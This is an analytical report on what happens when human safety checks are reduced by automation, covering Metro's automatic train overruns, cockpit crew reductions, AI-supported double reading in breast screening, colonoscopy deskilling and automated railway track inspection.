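WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service* compared about 220 overruns on the Red Line since December with 144 on the entire network in 2023. The first count covers less than four months on one line and the second covers a year on six, so the difference in rates was bigger than it looks. But the 2023 count may understate the usual rate of manual overruns, which occurred at a rate of nearly 300 a year that winter. Dividing the counts in the table by the number of stops gives about 1 overrun in 3,200 automatic stops and 1 in 40,000 manual ones, a twelvefold difference.

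### The commission's objections and Metro's reply

In April 2025 the commission refused to let Metro extend automatic driving to other lines. According to the minutes in WMSC (2025), its staff said that an overrunning train could hit people or equipment on the track, and that passengers might be unable to use every door, which could delay an evacuation. Metro projected about 360 overruns a year in automatic mode, similar to the level in 1996, before federal experts called for a systematic study of the problem. The commission concluded that automatic train operation (ATO) could not be relied on to stop trains at fixed locations, "which is the purpose of ATO". Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system* adds that about 38% of the overruns were by three or more cars.

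Metro replied that 99.97% of automatic stops were in the right place, but the same rate across the whole network would mean about 345 overruns a month. Metro also argued that its rules for protecting track workers did not depend on how trains were driven, that federal regulators did not require reports of overruns, and that other railways did not count them as safety events. But the two railways it used for comparison had platforms two cars longer than most or all of their trains. An eight-car Metro train fills its platform, so Metro has less room for error.

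Metro's strongest point was that stopping at platforms is separate from train detection. The overruns were not evidence that the fault behind Fort Totten had returned. The commission was objecting to a different hazard, which automatic driving had made worse.

Operators caused some of the overruns by misusing the automation. WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025) names two buttons that Metro suspected of contributing, one that cancelled a station stop and one that stopped automatic driving. Metro told operators not to press the first and later disabled it on its older cars. It restricted use of the second. An operator at Rosslyn had used that button to avoid a collision in 2005, so the new instruction had to prevent needless presses without making operators hesitate in an emergency. Metro blamed another 46 overruns at Judiciary Square station on false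 readings of the track markers.

These changes, or operators' growing experience, seem to have helped. In WTOP's *Metro gets approval to expand automation to Green and Yellow Lines* (2025), Metro's general manager, Randy Clarke, said the Red Line had 30 overruns in April and that overruns were "not a safety issue". The commission approved automatic driving on the Green and Yellow Lines on 20 May, and it began three days later. WTOP's *Metro's early tests of automated trains are positive on Green and Yellow* reported 25 overruns on those lines in the first ten days, compared with 40 on the Red Line in its first ten. A commission engineer still called the stopping equipment "very much antiquated technology".

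Automatic driving returned to the Blue, Orange and Silver Lines on 15 June 2025. WMATA's *Metro to launch Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver* (2025) says that operators remain in the cab to watch the track and close the doors. They still drive manually in bad weather, when workers are on the track and when trains in both directions share one track. This gives them some practice, though at irregular intervals. WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) found that during one period of track sharing in August, all five trains had switched to manual as required.

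The results for 2026 are unclear. According to an undated meeting summary from Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings, the commission was monitoring an increase in overruns after the whole network became automatic. The commission was tracking the 15 worst stations and expected Metro to produce a plan combining new operator procedures with other measures.

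## Airline cockpits: from three crew to two, and the case for one

Unlike Washington's Metro, which kept a person in the cab after automating the driving, airlines reduced the cockpit crew. Many airliners of the 1970s carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and almost all of today's fly with only the pilots. Removing the engineer largely worked. Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot sleep during cruise while the other flies alone, but in June 2025 Europe's aviation regulator concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping both at the controls.

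### What the flight engineer did

The first flight engineers were mechanics whom Pan American put aboard in 1933 because its Latin American routes had few repair facilities, according to the FAA's historian, Nick Komons, in FAA's *World* (1981). On one of its flying boats, they could reach the engines in flight.

By the 1940s the flight engineer's job had become running the aircraft's machinery so that the pilots could concentrate on flying. The two-engine DC-3 had 188 instruments, switches and other items that needed the pilots' attention. The four-engine Constellation had 629, but its maker gave 395 of them to the flight engineer, which left the pilots with 234.

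In 1948, after a series of crashes, the Civil Aeronautics Board required a flight engineer on four-engine airliners weighing more than 80,000 pounds. Weight has little to do with workload, and the limit exempted the 73,000-pound DC-4, the type involved in most of the crashes. The DC-6 was heavy enough but had no engineer's station, so the engineer had to sit on a jump seat, out of reach of the controls. The board argued that he would still be an extra pair of eyes. The flight engineer was a real safeguard on some aircraft, but the position was close to a formality on others from the beginning.

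Automation gradually took over the third crew member's work. On the Boeing 757 and 767, a computer system called EICAS monitored the engines and displayed a message when something needed attention, so nobody had to keep scanning the gauges. Boeing (2010) credits this system with supporting the move from three crew to two.

### The 1981 task force

In August 1980 the FAA certified the new McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80 airliner for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981, after an agreement that averted a pilots' walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981). Its members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) presents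 the findings of their 120-day inquiry.

The union mostly argued that a third person added a margin of safety by sharing the work, looking out for other aircraft and helping if a pilot collapsed, not that two pilots were unsafe. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others. Both sides also had money at stake. Pilots had long feared that more productive aircraft would put them out of work, and at one point American Airlines paid for a fourth person in its jets to satisfy two rival unions.

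The FAA had approved the original DC-9 for two pilots in 1965, when it replaced the weight limit with an assessment of workload, and by 1980 two-pilot aircraft made 42% of scheduled passenger departures. American airlines had no fatal accidents that year in more than four million flights. This is weak evidence that two-pilot crews were safe, because only about 1.7 million of those flights had two pilots. By the rule of three, having no fatal accidents in that many flights shows only that the fatal accident rate is probably below 1.8 per million. The industry-wide rate had been below 1 per million throughout the 1970s.

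The task force therefore went through older records as well:

| US passenger jets | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures, 1971–80 | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures, 1971–80 | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents per million hours, 1971–80 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| Mid-air collisions per million departures, 1967–79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Reported near-collisions per million departures, 1975–80 | 15.1 | 25.2 |

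Both sides could cite these figures. Injuries from turbulence on Boeing 747s explain most of the difference in the first row. Two-pilot crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per hour, because three-person crews flew longer flights. The two collision rates are based on five and six collisions. The task force excluded another collision, which involved a two-pilot DC-9 with a third qualified pilot on the jump seat. The near-collision data came from voluntary reports, and crews with a third person watching may notice more near-collisions.

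The best evidence for keeping the third crew member came from a confidential reporting scheme. Two-pilot crews apparently reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than three-person crews did. In 37% of the near-collisions that three-person crews reported seeing in time to avoid, the third person spotted the other aircraft first. The task force gave this evidence little weight because nobody had verified the reports. It also cited a study of landing accidents, which found that the third person had warned the pilot in only 2 of 12 approaches. Such a study is a poor guide to how often the third person catches errors, because it leaves out most approaches in which a warning prevented an accident.

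The three members unanimously concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. They had found the safety records of two- and three-person crews to be "statistically indistinguishable", and inferred that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The data did not justify that inference, because the numbers were too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction. Still, the union's leaders agreed to accept the verdict.

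### Why the removal worked

Later accident rates suggest that the task force was right. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives a worldwide rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights for 2025, less than half the rate for American two-pilot jets in the 1970s, though the definitions differ. Better engines, navigation and warning systems explain much of the improvement, so the lower rate does not show that flight engineers were useless. But if removing them had created a large new danger, it would probably have shown up by now.

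The move to two crew succeeded partly because designers removed the flight engineer's work before airlines removed the position. With the Therac-25, by contrast, AECL removed the interlocks but left the hazard they had guarded against. The two pilots left in the cockpit could also still check each other's decisions and take over from each other. Airlines gave up the third layer of human checking, which usually adds less than the second.

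The change was also slow enough for people to compare three-person and two-person crews. When United Airlines and its pilots disagreed about the Boeing 737, arbitrators found that two pilots should eventually be enough but that a third would improve safety while the aircraft was new. United kept the third person until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, while other airlines flew the same model with two. By the time of the task force, two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures.

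The task force also considered how to cover the jobs that the third person had been doing. It thought that looking out of the window was an inadequate way to avoid collisions, whatever the size of the crew, and urged the FAA to introduce electronic collision avoidance sooner. These systems detect other aircraft by radio, so they also work in cloud, and they later became standard on airliners. The task force recommended training pilots to recognise when a colleague was becoming incapacitated, and keeping cabin problems away from the cockpit.

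### How much manual skill pilots keep

After the flight engineer was removed, the two pilots were the only manual backup for an increasingly automated aircraft. Bainbridge had predicted that operators in this position would lose their skills. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

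The pilots' ability to control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

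This study was small and did not follow the same pilots over time, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), was less reassuring about hand-flying. It had 126 airline pilots fly an approach manually using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two results are compatible, since a pilot can become less precise and still fly acceptably.

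Regulators have mostly responded by recommending practice. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually when the workload was low, after an analysis found handling errors increasing. Three years later, the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots flew manually. The FAA's 2022 guidance on flightpath management covers monitoring and the use of automation as well as hand-flying. This broader approach fits the 2014 results better, because a pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the map display is mainly practising hand-flying, the skill that had held up.

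### The proposal for one pilot in cruise

Airlines usually carry extra pilots on very long flights so that the crew can take turns resting. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, there would be only two pilots, and one would fly alone during cruise while the other slept. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. *Single-pilot operations* would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

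The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires either arrangement to be at least as safe as today's two-pilot operations, with new equipment or procedures compensating for the missing pilot. The machine without review in the earlier worked example would fail this test, because the comparison is with the best arrangement already in use. Whoever wants the change must also show that it meets this standard.

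*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes a study that EASA commissioned from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers listed what a normal crew does in situations ranging from a call to air traffic control to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one pilot was resting. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at fatigue, boredom and waking up. The other, in an A350 simulator, looked at how a pilot alone would cope with equipment failures and other problems. The experiments assumed that each pilot would be alone for up to 150 minutes.

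### Incapacitation

A second pilot is most obviously useful when the first becomes incapacitated. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American data from the 1980s showing that 51 pilots became incapacitated on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charters and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, and all the deaths occurred on flights with a single pilot.

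They also mention the "1% rule", which authorities use to decide whether a pilot is medically fit to fly. It allows a pilot up to a 1% chance of incapacitation in a year, or about 1 in a million in any hour. The usual derivation assumes that a sudden collapse is dangerous during about a tenth of the flight, mainly near the ground, and that the other pilot then fails to recover the aircraft 1 time in 100:

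1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in a billion per hour.

So the rule assumes the second pilot has a catch rate of 99%. The 51 successful recoveries are consistent with that rate, but by the rule of three they show only that it is probably above 94%.

Cruise is the safest time for a pilot to collapse, since the autopilot can keep the aircraft steady while the other pilot wakes up. But someone or something has to detect the collapse and wake the other pilot. In a 1971 simulator study that Zon and Roelen cite, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds to notice subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of it. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

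Subtle problems also seem to be far more common than collapses. In the survey, pilots reported noticing one in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. This figure is rough because the survey didn't define "subtle" and the answers probably include a lot of ordinary tiredness. But tiredness still matters, because a pilot flying alone has no colleague to notice it.

### Fatigue, waking up and cross-checking

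In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls. Pilots flying alone also reported boredom, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The proposal would give pilots more chances to rest, but the study could not establish whether they would be less tired overall.

The sleeping pilot is also a weaker backup than one awake in the next seat. Sleep inertia, the grogginess people feel after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Existing European guidance lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then allows 20 minutes for recovery. The experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews handled an engine fire, but it had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews did report difficulty working as a team again.

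Pilots may not be able to keep to a fixed recovery period in a real emergency. Most participants in the other experiment found it hard to follow, especially if the person waking up was the captain. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave no time for one. At 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot would have about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask before losing useful consciousness.

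Pilots flying alone also have nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one participant chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back. We can't tell from one error how common such errors are, but it shows how a second pilot can help catch them. Zon and Roelen thought that software could check some predictable tasks, though certainly not every decision.

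Toilet breaks are the most mundane problem in the study, but they may be one of the hardest to engineer away. A pilot flying alone has to stay strapped in, and healthy pilots go an average of just over two hours between toilet visits, which is shorter than the 150 minutes in the experiments. If the pilot at the controls cannot wait, the aircraft temporarily depends on someone who has just woken up.

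### The 2025 verdict and the positions since

In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for flights with one pilot in cruise. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, reported that the agency had already said in January that cockpits would have to change first. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the equipment they planned to use, so nobody could assess how well it would compensate for the missing pilot. EASA's conclusion therefore does not show that flying this way is less safe.

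The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already so automated that, with further systems and new training, one pilot could manage long stretches of cruise. The aim is to need fewer pilots on long-haul flights. But Zon and Roelen, who assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, expected no economic benefit.

ALPA, which once fought for a third crew member, now opposes reducing crews from two pilots to one. Its *Aviation's Safeguard* presents the earlier change to two-person crews as acceptable because it followed rigorous testing. ALPA's *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* argues that pilots can see, feel, smell and hear trouble before sensors detect it, and that NASA and FAA research shows that the risks of single-pilot flying far outweigh the benefits. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a report on that research said its ultimate goal was to identify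 automation that could help two-pilot crews and eventually make smaller crews possible.

The main change in the evidence by 2026 is that automated aircraft have an even better safety record. Airbus' *Accident Rates* covers more than 293 million flights up to the end of 2025 by the newest generation of jets, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding the aircraft's safe limits. Their rate of fatal accidents from loss of control is 91% lower than the previous generation's, and they have had no such accidents in the past decade. But these flights had two pilots aboard. Using their record to justify flying with one pilot would repeat the mistake of judging the Therac-20's software by its record with interlocks in place.

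There is no count of how often the second pilot prevents an accident. Cleared to Dream, which opposes smaller crews, argues in a white paper that such interventions go under-reported because pilots often fix a problem completely. This is a fair point, but it also means opponents cannot say exactly how much safety the second pilot adds. EASA's current plan could supply some of the data. The agency wants manufacturers to put systems that monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload into ordinary two-pilot cockpits first, and it will consider smaller crews only if experience there shows a safety benefit. With both pilots still present, airlines could compare what the monitoring system detects with what the other pilot notices.

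## The second radiologist in breast screening

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). In a randomised Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software sorted the mammograms by risk, and about 90% went to only one radiologist. Radiologists did 44% less reading, and the rate of cancers that surfaced after a clear screening result was no worse, within a margin the researchers had set. None of the earlier cases had randomised evidence like this for reducing a human check, and nobody has counted how often a second pilot prevents an accident.

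### Why two people read each mammogram

Radiologists in screening programmes interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of breast cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's programme. Rare targets are easy to miss, as in the baggage-screening experiments. European guidelines therefore recommend two readers to maintain high *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening finds.

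The two radiologists read the mammograms independently, and a consensus meeting may settle doubtful cases. Reading independently keeps the second reader from being tempted simply to agree with the first, but both can still miss the same faint tumour.

Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that double reading doubles the labour for a task in which the vast majority of examinations turn out negative, while many regions are short of breast radiologists. Even with double reading, screening in Germany found only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, according to figures cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

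### Interval cancers

If both readers overlook a cancer, the programme records a normal result, so it cannot count its misses from its own readings. It has to wait for *interval cancers*, cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Doctors often find them because the woman notices a symptom. That happens however many people read the mammogram, so a programme can still count its failures after it reduces the number of readers.

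The number of cancers found at screening is a worse measure of safety than the number of interval cancers. A new method could find more slow-growing tumours, some of which would never have done any harm, and still miss more of the dangerous ones. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive and have a worse prognosis, as the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez explains in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

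Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), two radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sorted them into clear misses, minimal signs and true negatives, where there was nothing to find. Randomisation largely accounts for this when a trial compares two groups, because new tumours should be about equally common in both. Interval cancer counts also leave out slow-growing cancers that readers miss in one round and find in the next.

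### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups, and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), sets out what followed:

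- One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read examinations with a score of 10, roughly the riskiest tenth.
- Readers recalled women in the riskiest 1% for further tests by default, unless the alarm was obviously false.

The radiologists saw the score and the program's marks on suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every image, so the program could not clear a woman by itself, and a second radiologist still read the images most likely to show cancer.

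The trial had a *non-inferiority* design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a fixed margin. Testing for a significant difference would not be enough, because a small trial can easily fail to find one even when the new method is dangerous. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the researchers had to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was probably no more than 1.2 times the rate with standard double reading.

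At the control group's observed rate, a 20% increase would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. According to the registration, the researchers chose the margin with the workload in mind. Whether the time saved would justify that many extra cancers is a value judgement, but the researchers at least made it openly.

### The results

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening.

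| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears. It was about 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

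The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the control rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the 1.20 limit, so the new arrangement passed. In absolute terms, The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other. Miranda Gómez called this 12% reduction clinically relevant, but a difference of 11 women could easily be chance. The trial supports the claim that doing fewer second readings did little or no harm, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

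The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the two numbers would be similar. Most of them would therefore probably have surfaced later or not at all.

Screening can save lives by finding cancers early, but it can also lead to *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble and whose treatment does only harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, argues that the extra cancers found in the AI group suggest a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that none of the three MASAI analyses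 measured overdiagnosis or deaths. Later screening rounds could help settle this. If radiologists then find correspondingly more cancers in the control group, the AI group's extra cancers were caught earlier.

MASAI compared reduced second reading with the full existing safeguard, the same baseline EASA sets for smaller cockpit crews. No group in the trial had both AI and two readers for everyone, so it cannot show how much safety the second reader would still have added. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as a third reader, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this was superior to conventional reading. The best arrangement may therefore be to add the software and keep both radiologists, but that would save no labour.

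ScreenTrustCAD also tested replacing one of the two radiologists with AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, the remaining radiologist and the AI together found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Both results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, but they don't include interval cancers.

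### Other programs, places and years

MASAI tested one version of one program, Transpara 1.7.0. Strictly, evidence of reliability must be gathered again after any update, as with other software. The trial began in 2021 and reported its interval cancers in January 2026, so a health service that waits for evidence this good will usually have it for a version several years old.

Miranda Gómez listed other limits: the study covered one country and one type of mammography machine, its radiologists had moderate to high experience, and it had no data on race or ethnicity. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the American radiologist Dr Patel questioned how far the results apply in the United States, where one person usually reads each mammogram. AI would be an addition there, since there would be no second reader to remove. A Korean study in that kind of setting found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with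 AI support and 5.01 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

The trial also covered only one screening round, so it cannot show how radiologists' behaviour changes over years of working with AI. Two experiments that Sánchez describes give some reason for concern. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product would.

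The other experiment involved ten British screening readers and 60 examinations chosen to include many AI errors. On cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI's help and 39% with it. Apparently, readers were less suspicious of an image the AI had examined and not flagged than of one it had not examined.

This matters for MASAI's design because a low score both removed the second reader and signalled to the remaining reader that cancer was unlikely. If the program wrongly gave a cancer a low score, that one mistake could weaken both human checks, which is a common-cause failure. The interval cancer count already includes any harm this did during the trial, and the total was still acceptable. But readers who come to trust the score more each year may look less carefully at the images it marks as low risk.

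The trial probably also kept the radiologists in practice. Both groups attended the same four sites, so many of the same radiologists presumably read scans for both. The control group required more than 100,000 readings without AI. After full adoption that practice would disappear, as it did in the automated plants Bainbridge wrote about.

A programme that adopted MASAI's arrangement could return to full double reading if the interval cancer rate rose, but that signal would be slow, because diagnoses take up to two years to arrive, and noisy. In a programme the size of the control group, a 20% rise would mean about 112 interval cancers instead of 93, and chance alone typically moves a count that size by about 10. Returning to full double reading would take 79% more readings, which the health service could not quickly supply if it had trained fewer radiologists in the meantime.

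### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate means fewer later cancers and deaths, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

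Budzyń and colleagues (2025), whose study Sánchez reviews, studied records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. They examined only colonoscopies that doctors had done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

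Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are others besides deskilling. Nobody randomised the doctors or patients, and Sánchez notes that the season, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients could have caused the fall. For example, if doctors tended to use the new AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the examinations without AI. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence of deskilling that met the review's criteria and calls the result an early signal.

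A smaller study had a contrasting result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the independent work of six doctors after training with or without AI, and those who had trained with it did better. Both results could be true. A beginner may learn from the prompts what an adenoma looks like, while an expert who already knows may start to search less carefully.

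Even if the Polish fall was real deskilling, it would not by itself justify switching the AI off. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, a larger change than the Polish loss, although later studies of routine use have cast doubt on the benefit. The loss would matter most when the AI is unavailable or misses something, because patients then depend on the doctor's own skill. How far these findings apply to radiologists is also uncertain, since skills fade at different rates, as the airline pilots' hand-flying and navigation did. MASAI's registered outcomes did not include how well radiologists read without AI after using it.

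### Trials and national programmes in 2026

On 23 November 2026, England launched EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported in December that recruitment had begun. According to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026), the trial tests at 30 sites whether software can replace the human second reader. Replacing that reader would go further than MASAI, which kept two radiologists for the riskiest examinations.

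In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Ireland's health service, which is at an earlier stage, told The Irish Times that it was "exploring" the technology because of rising demand and staff shortages (*AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening*, 2026).

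*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises results from the use of AI in Danish and German screening programmes. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and readers' workload fell by about a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gains.

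Researchers in Norway have studied a larger reduction in human reading. Their analysis of 30,724 past examinations, as described by Yao and Chae, suggested that sending only the high-risk ones to a radiologist could cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. A programme with double reading can cut its readings by more than half only if no person reads some of the images. MASAI provides no direct evidence about whether that is safe, because a radiologist looked at every woman's mammogram.

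## Visual inspection of railway track in the United States

Federal rules dating from 1971 require American railroads to have people look over their track, usually twice a week on busy main lines. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, allowed railroads to halve those inspections if they also measured the track by machine at least once a month. The railroads had no randomised evidence like that from Swedish breast screening, but the FRA set a numerical trigger for returning to the old schedule, which none of the earlier cases had. The trigger responds quickly to defects the machine measures but not at all to other kinds, which are the main reason for still sending an inspector.

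### What inspectors see and what machines measure

Inspectors walk along the track or drive slowly over it in a *hi-rail vehicle*, a truck with extra wheels that fit the rails. They look for cracked rails, loose fasteners, rotting ties (the crosswise timbers that hold the rails in place), shifting stone under the track, poor drainage and encroaching plants. They also check switches and *frogs*, the parts that let a wheel cross another rail.

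Automated inspection measures *track geometry*, the position and shape of the rails. Sensors on a locomotive or railcar record the distance between the rails, the height of one relative to the other, and any dips or bends. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021), a report to Congress, these systems measure the distance between the rails to within 0.04 inches. An inspector on foot with good hand tools will more likely get within an eighth of an inch. Leffler points out in *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that the machines also measure track under the weight of a loaded train.

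Railroads argue that track geometry reveals other problems, because the rails eventually move if ties rot or the stone shifts. In The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, said the machines look at "the ultimate performance" of the track. The argument is plausible for slow decay, but a rail can break or a tree can fall across the line the day after the machine has passed.

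Norfolk Southern (2025), one of the largest freight railroads, replied that other checks cover sudden problems. Railroads must make special inspections after storms and floods, and the signal system detects most broken rails. The company added that required visual inspections found no broken rails in its 18-month test of automated inspection. But it had reduced those inspections for 15 of the 18 months, and there were only a few broken rails to find.

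The industry accepts that a person must inspect some things visually, and the Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) lists vegetation and frogs (the parts of the track where two rails cross) as examples. The NTSB went further after an Amtrak train derailed at Joplin, Montana, in 2021, warning that automated inspection should not "supplant an inspector physically examining a track", according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025).

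### 4.54, 0.01 and 26%

In *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, Judge Smith (2023) repeats the railroad's observation that visual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles and automated inspection found 4.54, a ratio of 454 to 1 in favour of automation. The industry also cites a ratio of 200 to 1 from a BNSF test.

These figures almost certainly count only geometry defects. The Hill quotes BNSF as claiming that the technology was better at "detecting geometry defects". If 0.01 were the rate for all defects, inspectors would be finding almost nothing. But BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), a notice from the track workers' union, reports that inspectors at another railroad, CSX, found 252 defects in 56,989 miles in April 2026. That is 0.44 per 100 miles, and none of them was a geometry defect.

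Counting defects found per mile inspected also makes frequent inspections look less effective than they are. Suppose 100 miles of track develops one defect a month. A machine that covers the track once that month and finds the defect has a rate of 1 per 100 miles. Inspectors who cover it eight times and find the same defect have a rate of 0.125 per 100 miles, although neither missed a defect.

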